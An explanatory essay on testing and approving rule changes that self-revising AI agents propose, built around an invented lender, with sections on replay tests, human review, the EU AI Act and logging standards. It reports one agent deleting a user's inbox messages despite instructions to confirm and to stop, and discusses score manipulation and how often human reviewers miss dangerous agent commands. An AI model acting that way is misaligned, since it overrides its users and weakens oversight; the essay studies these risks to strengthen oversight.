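The software accepts a rule change only if the target measure improves by at least 0.05 on one failed case and no measure falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed case. For example, it rejects a rule that lowers the score for tool choice in one case from 0.90 to 0.80, even if the rule raises task completion on a different, failed case from 0.40 to 0.70.

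Each round replays up to three failed cases and up to two protected cases, which are past cases that the system handled well, to see whether the rule change would worsen the result. The Harness draws its protected cases from sessions in which something went wrong, because it saves no others, and it protects the measures on which those sessions still scored well. A lender that copied this design would test new rules only on applications that had already caused trouble, leaving the thousands that went smoothly unprotected.

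### When replay is impossible

Some cases are hard to replay. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the software would have to rebuild the whole computing environment for each test. The Harness then uses a forward trial: it leaves the rule in force and watches the next three sessions. If p₀ is the share of earlier sessions with the failure and p is the share during the trial, the rule stays if

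p = 0 or p ≤ p₀ − 0.05

The forward trial is a much easier test to pass. When there is no history, the software sets p₀ to 1, so a rule passes if just one of the three sessions avoids the failure. If the failure occurs by chance in half of all sessions, a useless rule will pass seven times out of eight. The trial also does not replay any protected cases, so it cannot detect harm the rule causes elsewhere.

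Another objection applies to decisions about people. The new rule is already in force during the trial, so real applicants would be refused under a rule that nobody had tested. A lender could avoid this by keeping the old rule in force and recording what the new one would have decided, much as Microsoft's sign-in agent does with new policies in report-only mode.

### What the Harness rejected

Tayebati and colleagues compared the same agent with and without the Harness in 16 matched pairs. They used four models and three families of benchmarks: 168 tasks with everyday apps, 10 command-line tasks, and 164 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The agent attempted each task four times.

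The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the software kept 1,244. Of the 383 rules it rejected after a replay, 172 did not fix the failure that prompted them. The other 211, or 55%, fixed it but broke a protected case. One measure of task completion fell by 0.60. A test of only the original failure would have accepted all 211.

The count of 211 could be too high or too low. Each round replayed at most two protected cases, chosen without regard to the rule, so the replays must have missed some harm. But agents vary from run to run, and the researchers did not check how often a repeated replay gives the same verdict, so some of the apparent harm may be chance. The scoring can also be wrong. During development, the language models that scored the sessions wrongly marked agents down for using the Harness's own tools. This affected 14% of the explanations the researchers sampled, until they rewrote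 the scoring instructions.

Many of the rules that stayed had weaker support. The paper attributes every verdict without a replay to the forward trial, which is about 1,500 of the 2,306 by subtraction. Replay has a larger share in the paper's separate log of test events, so the exact split is uncertain. In Terminal-Bench, where only the forward trial was possible, the software kept all 70 proposed rules, so there is no sign that the trial filtered any out.

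Average task scores were higher with the Harness in all 16 pairs, but only two of the 16 confidence intervals exclude zero. In the largest comparison, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Spending rose by a factor of 1.72, from about $177 to $304. Tayebati and colleagues report that runs took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long, but their table includes a rise from 20 to 175 seconds per attempt, nearly nine times. A lender that tests a few rules a month might not mind the delay, but a payment system that must answer within a second could not wait for such checks before each decision.

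The study also assumes that the agent does not try to manipulate the scores or store instructions where the test does not reach. It did not include the most obvious comparison, in which the same agent adopts its rules without testing them. It therefore shows that many proposed rules do harm, but not how much an operator gains by testing them.

### Tested and untested adoption

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent compared two ways of adopting new skills. An agent worked through the same 50 command-line tasks in five rounds and wrote new skills after each round. In one arm, it adopted every skill. In the other, each skill had to pass a format check, a replay on 14 separate tasks and a review by a language model for invented or contradictory advice. The software then added skills to the working set only if they improved the set's overall results.

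| Tasks solved | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every skill adopted | 48% | 60% | 62% | 52% | 50% |
| Only tested skills adopted | 52% | 58% | 62% | 68% | 72% |

By the fifth round, the untested set contained 179 skills and the tested set contained 37. Without the replay on separate tasks, the final score would have been 62% instead of 72%, which makes the replay the most valuable check.

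The researchers also tried to repair the untested set of skills afterwards. Removing eight harmful skills recovered only 2 points, because the agent had relied on them when writing later skills. If this is typical, a later clean-up cannot replace testing before adoption.

These results come from only 50 tasks, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The agent had also learned from the same tasks that produced the scores. On a different set of 200 simpler tasks, the agent solved 69.0% with tested skills and 65.5% with untested ones, a much smaller gap. Testing probably matters most when tasks are long and rules have many chances to interfere with each other.

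### Averages and lucky results

Many systems that revise themselves use a simpler test and keep any change that raises the average score. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *SAGE* that, across five benchmarks and four models, changes that passed this test broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the cases that the system already handled correctly. The average doesn't reveal this, because a change that fixes 41 cases and breaks 40 still raises it.

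One way to test a rule change is to compare the old and new versions case by case. A case that only the new version gets right is a win, and a case that only the old version gets right is a loss. Cases on which the two agree are ignored. The test then calculates how likely a result at least this good would be if the change were no real improvement. If wins and losses count equally, this is the chance of getting at least as many heads as there were wins when tossing a fair coin once for each win or loss. At least five wins in eight would happen by luck 36% of the time, so a result of five wins and three losses does not pass the test. Eight wins and no losses would happen by luck 0.4% of the time.

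An operator can also give each loss the weight of λ wins, where λ is at least 1, and cap the share of good cases that a change may break. With this test, the share of broken cases fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark and stayed the same in the other. The final scores were higher in all 20.

Test results can differ by chance enough to matter. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026), a tool for testing the instructions of coding agents, measured one unchanged set of instructions twice and got results 3.3 points apart. An operator who had edited the instructions between the two tests could easily have attributed the difference to the edit.

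Wang and colleagues' guarantee covers only one comparison, but a system that revises itself tests rules on the same past cases repeatedly. If a useless rule has a 5% chance of passing, a system that proposes 100 useless rules will adopt about five. An operator can limit this by keeping some cases out of the routine tests and using them only for occasional checks. In the chip-design study, the third round of new lessons, 52 in all, was rejected after a check on a validation set. On a separate set of tasks, those lessons did lower the success rate, from 80.0% to 75.5%.

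### Good rules that are harmful together

In one of the Harness runs, the average number of active rules rose from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last, while the agent's advantage over its unmodified copy fell from +0.017 to −0.016. Each rule had passed its own test. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the agent may have had too much to read or that some of the rules may have contradicted each other, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

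The Harness guards against this by replaying every saved case under the full set of rules and raising an alarm if any measure falls by 0.05 or more. This check missed the decline, probably because the loss was small on each task and spread over many tasks, most of which the software had never saved. A replay also may not reproduce how the agent searched the 70 rules for the relevant ones in live use.

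Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a more sudden failure in *HarnessX*, a system that edits an agent's instructions, tools and control software. In tests on customer service for a telecoms company, HarnessX added a reminder to the agent's instructions in each of five rounds. Compliance with the company's rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as the later reminders began to conflict with earlier ones. A sixth reminder also passed the test, and compliance dropped to 80.7%.

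The test was supposed to reject any edit that broke a task the agent could already do. But it counted a task as done if either of two attempts succeeded, so it could miss a large drop in reliability. Suppose an agent's chance of success on a task falls from 95% to 60%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts falls only from 99.8% to 84%, so the task will usually still pass. Several edits can each reduce the agent's reliability in this way before anything visibly fails. A language model that reviewed the sixth edit noted that the previous five were all of the same kind, but it approved the edit because those five had worked. The system recovered two rounds later, after it replaced the accumulated reminders with a single structural change.

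In another HarnessX run, on research questions, the success rate peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round and ended at 49.5% after 15 rounds. When the system instead kept several versions of the instructions and sent each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks, the final rate was 87.4%. A lender could likewise use different versions of its rules for different kinds of applicant, but it would then have to justify the differences.

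Accumulated edits can also distort a single rule. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a series of edits to a rule for extracting numbers from documents. Each edit made sense for the document that prompted it, but the agent could not see which earlier documents the rule was meant to handle, so the rule drifted towards fitting the latest one. Linking each rule to the cases behind it made it possible to separate the evidence into two stable rules.

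### Fixed floors in a bank

*ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published system to the invented lender's. The system, at the Canadian bank BMO, maintains an agent that audits the payslips, tax forms and other documents people submit with mortgage applications. A language model proposes changes to the agent's written procedures, and tests on past cases determine which changes the agent can use.

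The test sets a floor for each category of case. If P₀ is the version at the start of a round of maintenance and P′ is the proposed version, then for every category c:

pass rate of P′ on c ≥ 0.95 × pass rate of P₀ on c

In one experiment, a per-category floor with a 5% tolerance rejected four of nine proposals. All four looked good on total accuracy and cost, but improved one category while making another worse. There is little evidence for choosing 5%. Final accuracy was 76.2% with that tolerance, 74.8% with no tolerance and 74.3% with no floor, and these differences are well within the noise.

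The choice of P₀ as the reference matters more, because it prevents the gradual drift that the lender's monthly updates could cause within a round of maintenance. But the next round starts from a new reference, so Shu and colleagues also store the cases that earlier rounds resolved and retest a sample of them. They replayed four successive 15-day periods of real feedback with and without the stored cases. The pass rate on past cases stayed near 84% with them, but fell from 85.7% to 70% without them. This is good evidence for keeping protected cases permanently, since the system was losing its own repairs within two months.

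Past test results can also become outdated when the underlying model changes, even if the rules stay the same. One of Giampieri's sets of instructions raised success by 66.7 points with the model it was written for, but by only 5.6 points with a stronger model that already did most of what the instructions asked. An operator that replaces the model therefore has to test the old rules again and check whether each is still worth keeping.

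### The lender's rule on past loans

Before adopting version 13, the invented lender could have tested it on 4,000 past applications, 500 of them from seasonal workers. Under version 12, the lender approved 2,600 of the 4,000, and 156 of those borrowers defaulted. Under the proposed rule, it would refuse applicants whose income fell in two of the last six months, which would reverse 130 of the approvals. Half of those 130 went to seasonal workers.

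The last column of the table shows a variant that exempts people whose income falls at the same time every year.

| | Version 12 | Proposed rule | Proposed rule with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 2,600 | 2,470 | 2,535 |
| Expected defaults | 156 (6.0%) | 133 (5.4%) | 137 (5.4%) |
| All applicants approved | 65% | 62% | 63% |
| Seasonal workers approved | 61% | 48% | 61% |

If the lender tests only for defaults and accepts any rule that cuts them by at least half a percentage point, it will adopt the proposed rule. The rule would still pass if the lender also limited the fall in overall approvals to 5 points, because overall approvals fall by only about 3. The harm shows up only in the last row, where approvals of seasonal workers fall by 13 points.

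A test with protected cases can reject the rule if the lender replays enough of them. The natural protected cases are loans that the lender approved and the borrower repaid. The rule would refuse 107 of these 2,444 borrowers, including 61 seasonal workers. If the lender drew two cases at random, as few as the Harness uses, it would have only about a 9% chance of finding a borrower the rule would refuse. With 50 cases, the chance would be about 89%.

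The Harness's strict condition, that no replayed case may get worse, does not suit lending, because any rule that makes credit harder to get will refuse somebody who would have repaid. The version with the exemption still refuses 46 such people, so it would fail a full replay too. A floor for each group, as at BMO, works better. With a limit of 5 points per group, the lender would reject the original proposal and accept the version with the exemption. That version cuts defaults almost as much, because 19 of the 65 other applicants whose approvals the rule reversed had defaulted, compared with 4 of the 65 seasonal workers.

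The lender can answer this question from past loans only because the new rule refuses more people than the old one. To test a rule that approves more people, it would need to know whether applicants it refused would have repaid, and it has no record of that. The eBay fraud detector had a similar gap in its data. A lender that relies on replay will therefore find it easier to justify new refusals than new approvals.

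### Who chooses the cases and measures

The lender got its result because someone had decided to count seasonal workers separately. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of protected cases largely determines which harms their test can detect. At BMO, the categories are routine cases, answers with no basis in the documents, and unusual cases that the policies do not cover. These suit a document checker, but they would not show whether the agent had become worse at reading seasonal workers' payslips. Shu and colleagues say that any deployment would still need regular audits for demographic bias.

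Software can calculate how a rule affects each group, but people have to decide which groups deserve a floor and how large a loss is acceptable. Even the lender's better rule refuses 46 people who would have repaid in order to avoid 19 defaults. Whether that is fair depends on how much a default harms the borrower as well as the lender, and on how easily the 46 could borrow elsewhere. An engineer who sets the tolerance at 5 points has made these judgments, perhaps without noticing. People with authority over lending policy should therefore make the choice and write it down before the results come in, preferably in the change plan.

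Protected cases also favour people who did well under the old rules. Giampieri tested Cortex by planting five harmful instructions. Cortex kept none of them, but it never judged the three that reached the agent, because it had tried them mostly on tasks the agent was already failing, where results had little room to get worse. Similarly, if the old rules had wrongly refused nearly all seasonal workers, the lender would have had few good outcomes to protect, and an equally bad new rule would have passed. To correct this, someone has to review old refusals, judge each one individually, and add the right answers to the test set.

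Planting bad rules is useful for auditors too. An auditor could submit a rule known to hurt a particular group and see whether a lender's admission test stops it, instead of only reading the lender's description of the test. The lender in this example would have failed this check if it tested only for defaults.

The system that proposes rules should not be able to remove protected cases, since removing the cases a rule fails is the easiest way to pass. It can suggest new ones, for example from complaints and successful appeals. If the lender had added Ms A's file to its test set after she complained, any later change that brought back the same refusal would have been checked against her case.

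## Human supervision of rule changes

People can supervise a decision system by checking its decisions one at a time or by checking the rules that produce them.

Someone who checked the invented lender's version 13 refusals one by one would probably have found little wrong, because each file showed a real fall in income and the rule required a refusal. The problem is visible only when someone compares seasonal workers with other applicants. A person who reviewed the rule beforehand, with test results for each group, would have seen the 13-point fall in seasonal workers' approvals, and that one review would have covered 4,000 decisions.

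In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) calls it an "oversight fallacy" to hold people accountable for a system's outputs when its designers made the important choices much earlier. Santoro wants public bodies to decide in advance what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and when it must pause. The essay offers an argument rather than evidence, since its main example is a fictional city.

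Someone still has to check individual decisions, because whoever writes a rule cannot foresee every applicant. But version 13 removed the reviewer from these cases, which made it more important to check the rule itself.

### Control, oversight and Article 14

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, terms that laws often use interchangeably. Control takes place before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place through review after the fact or through policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid them in the future. Requiring an employee to approve each change at the lender before it takes effect is control. A monthly audit of changes already adopted is oversight, and it can stop a bad rule only if the auditor also has a means of control, such as the power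 to suspend the rule.

Oversight fails if the people involved cannot recognise a failure. Manheim and Homewood warn that an employee who merely approves what the computer has already determined gives the process "a veneer of human oversight". They want operators to document, for each method of supervision, the risks it addresses, what people do, the conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. The lender would have to record, for example, that its reviewers see a rule's effect only on groups that the test counts separately.

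Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

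Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

Article 14 does not expressly require a person to approve a rule change. A provider could meet much of it with a screen that lets employees reverse individual refusals. But employees who learned how version 12 worked and never heard about version 13 could hardly claim to understand the system's limits. A lender therefore needs to tell its supervisors about rule changes even when they don't have to approve them. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act relies on oversight without defining it clearly, which leaves standards bodies to work out what makes it meaningful.

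### Three arrangements and their workload

Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves every change, so each change has a named approver. But this requires a steady supply of people who understand lending and can read test results, and the review queue grows as fast as the system can write proposals.

A lender can instead require a person's approval only for changes above a certain risk level. Someone has to define that level in advance, and something other than the system that proposed a change has to classify it. The lender could use its change plan as the dividing line. Changes within the plan would take effect if they passed the admission test, and the rest would need a person's approval. The main danger is that a harmful change looks minor and takes effect without a person reviewing it.

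Under the third arrangement, people approve the amendment procedure and audit its results. They choose the tests, the tolerances and the protected cases, and later examine a sample of the adopted changes. This takes the least time but the most expertise, and some bad rules will affect applicants before an audit finds them.

The difference in workload depends on how long a review takes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants had 10 minutes to check each court case against a list of requirements. A proposed lending rule affects many people, so 20 minutes is a modest assumption for reading the rule and its test results. The table uses two hours for a thorough review, in which someone also reads some of the affected files.

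| Arrangement | Assumed work for 1,000 proposals | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | 1,000 reviews of 20 minutes | 333 |
| Approve changes above a risk level | 100 reviews of 2 hours | 200 |
| Approve the procedure and audit results | 40 hours on the procedure, 50 audits of 2 hours | 140 |

A 333-hour review would occupy one person full-time for more than eight 40-hour weeks. Running the admission test first would shorten it. In the Harness experiments described earlier, the software kept 54% of the proposed rules. At that rate, a person would review 540 of 1,000 proposals, which would take 180 hours. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth takes slightly longer, but allows six times as much time for each proposal reviewed.

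### Protecting the amendment procedure

These arrangements work only if the system cannot change them. Suppose the lender's procedure requires approval for any rule that replaces human review with refusal, but the system can narrow that requirement to rules that reverse more than 10% of all decisions. After that change, version 13 would have passed without a reviewer and without breaking the amended procedure, because it reversed only 130 of 4,000 decisions in the test on past loans.

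The protection has to be in software that the system cannot edit, since a language model may not follow an instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

A fixed procedure can still contain a weak approval rule. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of coding agents that propose and approve their own working rules. The rules change, but the code that validates and enforces them stays fixed. A proposal normally needs at least two approvers, but after it has waited 24 steps, the software can supply the missing approvals. In 60 of the runs, the agents made 497 proposals and adopted 405.

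This seems to have worked well enough for software. Teams with the rule-making process passed 19.8% of the groups of acceptance tests, compared with 14.1% for similar teams without it. For a lender, the same shortcut would treat a busy reviewer's silence as consent, so letting unanswered proposals lapse would be safer.

People still need a way to amend the procedure, because its tests and tolerances may turn out to be wrong. Amending it should take longer than changing an ordinary rule and should involve different people, so that an employee who wants a particular rule adopted cannot first relax the test it has to pass.

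### The approval loop in Agent Gym

Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT GYM*, describe a system from Google Cloud that puts a person at the centre of each rule change. Their example is an agent that checks invoices. The system leaves the agent itself alone and adds correction rules that act on its output. An accountant might notice, for instance, that the agent rejects one supplier's invoices for lacking a form that the supplier does not need. The correction then goes through these steps:

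1. The accountant opens one of the rejected invoices and explains the mistake in ordinary language.
2. A language model drafts a rule, using the case, the existing rules and a written rules book. It aims for conditions narrow enough to match only the intended invoices but general enough to cover similar ones later.
3. Ordinary code checks that the rule has a valid format and matches the rejected invoice. The code then runs the rule's conditions on a sample of other invoices. If the rule matches some that it should not, the language model narrows it, for example by adding the supplier's name or a range of amounts. After three attempts, any remaining problem goes to the accountant with a warning.
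4. The accountant approves the rule, asks for a revision or turns it down. A revised rule goes through the checks again, and no rule applies without explicit approval. For some rules, a senior manager may also have to approve.
5. Before saving the rule, the software looks for conflicts with existing ones, such as two rules with the same priority and scope. It makes a dated backup of all the rules, then records who approved the new one, when, and for which cases.

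The language model cannot skip the checks because they run in code. The design also partly protects the amendment procedure. An accountant can approve a correction, but several administrators must approve changes to the rules book or the agent's own logic.

The checks show that a rule matches the intended cases in the sample, but not that the correction is right, so the paper's phrase "guarantees rule correctness" overstates what they establish. Some corrections also call a language model to work out the new values, so an accountant who approves the rule has not seen every result it will produce. If a lender used automatic narrowing, a condition naming one employer might remove all the unwanted matches in a sample while treating that employer's staff differently for no good reason.

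The evaluation is thin. Omran and colleagues provide a working version for invoices and a public suite of software tests for parts such as the format check, conflict detection and the search for unwanted matches. They report no figures on whether the corrected decisions were more accurate or how often experts approved a bad rule. Agent Gym therefore shows that an operator can build such a loop, but not how well the person in it performs.

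### Deletions, trials and expiry dates

A system can also do harm by removing rules. *When Rules Learn* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improves searches for past Chinese court cases. The agent writes rules for expanding a search query, for example by adding synonyms for legal terms. It tests combinations of rules on 100 queries and deletes rules it classifies as ineffective. With the strongest of four language models, the chosen rules found an average of 61.6% of the relevant cases for 700 other queries, compared with 60.5% for three rules written by people.

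The researchers tried to prevent hasty deletions with repeated votes. The model first answered seven times whether to delete any rule, then seven times which one to delete. The software deleted a rule only if more than half of the answers agreed at each stage. Even so, the strongest model deleted several rules that had performed almost as well as the best one it kept, sometimes after too few experiments.

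The instructions told the model to delete cautiously but also to keep to about six rules. The strongest model ended with an average of 5.8 rules, and Tao and colleagues conclude that it gave too much weight to the target. A much smaller model made the opposite mistake and kept 37.8. Seven votes can cancel out random errors, but they all come from one model with the same instructions, so they may share a misreading. Some of the deletions may have been harmless, because two good rules can be redundant. To find out, someone has to test the rule set with and without each deleted rule.

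A lender needs to apply the same admission test and approval to deleting a rule as to adding one. Version 12's referral rule was a safeguard, but a system that counted only defaults might have classified it as a useless delay. Agent Gym lets people switch a rule off without erasing it, which makes a mistaken removal easier to undo.

Du and colleagues propose making new rules provisional. A rule would start in an advisory or shadow mode, like the report-only policies of Microsoft's sign-in agent. It would then apply within a limited scope, expand only after successful trials, and include conditions for its revision or expiry. They have not tested these proposals.

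Expiry dates would force someone to reconsider forgotten rules, but they would also delete any rule that nobody renewed in time. If the referral rule in version 12 had lapsed while the responsible manager was on holiday, applicants would have lost a safeguard without anyone deciding to remove it. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to rules that refuse people than to rules that protect them. They also add work. Renewing 1,000 adopted rules every year, at 20 minutes each, would take another 333 hours a year.

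### How often reviewers catch errors

Recent experiments give little reason to assume that a reviewer will notice a bad change. The largest, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before running a command. Researchers replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

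Human testers added almost nothing to the automated check. It blocked 937 of the commands, and testers caught only six that it missed, for a combined total of 943. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the check its default. The testers also faced no consequences for mistakes in the test environment, so a loan manager with a reputation to protect might do better. But low stakes alone do not explain why testers got worse as the session went on.

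Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar trend in real work. They studied 11,429 reviews of code from AI agents by 400 people. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's first and last reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, the agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality.

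None of the participants in these studies were reviewing lending rules. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical research on oversight uses narrow and often artificial checking tasks. Even so, an operator that relies on human approval should have to show that its own reviewers do better than the study participants did.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

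If reviewers catch so little, their approval may do little more than record that someone signed off. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that more approval requests can even make a system less safe, because a reviewer who has approved 300 harmless actions is likely to approve the harmful one that follows. This is a serious objection to requiring approval for every change, but a weaker one to the other two arrangements.

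Suppose that reviewers catch a share d₀ of harmful changes when they see every proposal, and a larger share d₁ when they see only a few. If a filter sends them a share f of the harmful changes, they catch more with the filter when

f × d₁ > d₀

By Anthropic's figures, a reviewer with a lighter workload detects 17% of harmful changes and a tired reviewer detects 5%. Filtering is therefore better than sending everything to a tired reviewer if f, the share of harmful changes that the filter passes on for review, exceeds 0.29. A filter that missed two-thirds of the harmful changes would still be slightly better. But even a perfect filter would leave 83% of them undetected at these rates, so a lighter workload is not enough.

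People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests for permission. Some of those users probably just wanted a different plan, so the higher rejection rate does not show that they found more errors.

Yan's experiment gives reason not to expect too much from advance decisions. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes did things they had not requested. Some approved each action. Others set rules in advance for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, with the options "allow", "ask" or "never".

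The people with standing rules saw fewer requests, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested behaviour. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of what the assistant asked for. A lender's managers could make the same mistake by approving a procedure that sends every doubtful change back to them. The procedure has to settle some decisions in advance, for example by forbidding automatic changes that replace human review with refusal.

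Better evidence should also help reviewers, but a clearer display does not always provide it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested their new display of an agent's work with 12 people. The participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In earlier rounds of the research, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

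The system's recommendation can also mislead reviewers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), when the AI had low confidence, people adopted 77% of its correct suggestions and 61% of its incorrect ones. A lender could therefore show reviewers the effect on each group and some of the affected files before showing them the system's argument for the rule. Reviewers should also check that the rule stays within the tolerances managers set before the test. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) likewise recommends that people in AI-assisted social science make key decisions before they see results, though the study did not measure how reviewers behaved.

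The lender can check whether any of this works by testing its reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they approve most of the planted errors, the lender should not count their approval as a safeguard, even if its written procedure lists it as one. The paper also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and having the system slow down or pause low-priority work when the queue gets too long.

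The power to suspend a rule is useful even when reviewers fail to spot a problem in advance. Version 13 was in force for 23 days and wrongly refused 65 seasonal workers. If those refusals were spread evenly, an employee who suspended the rule after a week would have limited them to about 20. The employee would need an approved earlier version to return to and the authority to act on a suspicion, since proving harm could take longer than the 23 days. Suspending a good rule also has a drawback, but at the lender it would only have made more applicants wait for a reviewer.

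## Recording which rule was in force

Whoever suspends a rule also has to find the people it affected. On 2 April, the invented lender's live system went back to the old treatment of falling incomes. Only records made at the time can show which applicants were refused under version 13 and how that version came into force.

### Decision records and change records

A decision record stores the evidence of one decision. Besides the exact time, it needs at least these items:

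| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as the system received them | Nobody can tell whether the system relied on a wrong or outdated figure |
| Rule-set version | An employee may check the case against the wrong rule |
| Model version | A supplier may have replaced a language model without any edit to the lender's own rules |
| Output, with any score and cut-off | A later rerun may give a different result, and nobody would notice |
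| Human action | A decision that a person reviewed looks the same as one that nobody saw |

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes a transaction that scores 0.72 and is not reviewed because the threshold is 0.75. If it turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator needs a record of the score and the threshold, not just the outcome, to work out whether the model scored it too low or someone set the threshold too high.

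A record can also contain enough to repeat a decision but not enough to judge it. Solozobov argues that to judge a decision, an investigator needs to know whether the right data were available and whether the model suited the task. If Ms A's employer had reported the wrong salary, even a complete decision record would show only the wrong figure.

Much of what an investigator needs in order to judge a decision belongs in a separate record of the rule change:

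- who or what proposed the change, and whether a person or a language model made the complaint behind it
- the rule before and after
- the test results, for each group, and the set of cases that produced them
- who approved the change, or the fact that the system adopted it alone
- when the rule started and stopped applying, and why it stopped
- how the rule treats applications that are already waiting

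If the change is an update to learned weights, the record also has to identify the training data. The engineering guide in aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends a unique identifier for each dataset and each training run, so that a provider can trace how it produced a model. The record should include rejected proposals too, because a rule that passed on the twentieth attempt may have passed by luck.

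Human involvement is the easiest part to record badly. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions miss failures in how people delegate work, supervise it and repair mistakes. An "approved" entry does not show whether the approver saw the results for seasonal workers, or how long they spent on the file.

### What the AI Act requires

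Article 12 of the AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations that may lead to a risk or a substantial modification, monitoring the system after its release, and helping deployers monitor its operation.

The article therefore covers rule changes, at least those that might be substantial. A provider can rarely tell whether a change is substantial without examining it, so in practice the log has to include every change. But the article doesn't explicitly require this or list what an entry about a change must contain.

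The only detailed list in Article 12 applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. It covers the period of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance notes, wrongly presents a similar list as the minimum for every high-risk system. Even a lender that followed that list would not have to record which version of its rule set was in force.

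Under Articles 19 and 26, providers must keep the logs under their control, and deployers must keep theirs for at least six months. Unless another law required it to wait, the lender could delete Ms A's log entry in mid-September, and the entry would then be unavailable for a complaint made in October.

These duties concern logs and don't specify how long anyone must keep the old rules. A log entry that points to version 13 is of little use if the lender has deleted that version. Annex IV does require technical documentation to describe relevant changes "made by the provider" over the system's life. That wording fits an engineer's update better than a rule the system adopted on its own, although a regulator could reasonably treat the provider as responsible for both.

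### The draft standards

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps, but the two on logging are unfinished. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was out for public comment. The international text supplies the technical foundation, and the European one connects it to the AI Act. A catalogue entry for the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, about six months before the duties apply to lenders.

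The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further ahead. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the EU's Official Journal cited it in October. Providers that follow a cited standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law, but no provider can yet claim that presumption for logging.

The European draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from logs how a system was working, so that an authority or the provider can check that it matched "the version placed on the market". This suits a product that doesn't change. At the lender, a log that met this definition could show that the system no longer matched its original version, but not which later version was in force. The draft does have a clause on events that indicate potential substantial modifications. It also requires the provider to keep logs, if the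 harm is irreversible, until someone can identify and attribute it. That could take far longer than six months for a rule whose effect on seasonal workers appears only when someone compares groups.

The draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists a timestamp, a source, an event code, data and a severity level as possible contents of a log entry. A rule-set version would fit under data, but the draft does not mention it. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, shows that the required content mostly concerns errors: error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. Ms A's refusal was not an error in this sense, because the software applied version 13 correctly.

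Public comments could still improve the European text. However, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) have introduced a temporary shortcut that lets an AI standard skip its final vote if the public enquiry goes well. They then hold the comments for the next edition. If they use the shortcut here, the first published version may keep the definition that fits changing systems badly.

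### Versions that nobody overwrites

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes software from its authors' company, Aurite AI, that checks each action an AI agent tries to take and records the decision. Customers can define new types of action, such as refunding an order, and later change the definitions. After a change, an old entry that names the action no longer shows what the name meant when the entry was recorded.

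The same thing could happen at the lender. Suppose rule 7 covers people with falling incomes, and the February log contains entries that read "rule 7 applied". In February, rule 7 sent these people to a reviewer. If the lender overwrites it in March with a rule that refuses them automatically, the February entries will appear to record automatic refusals.

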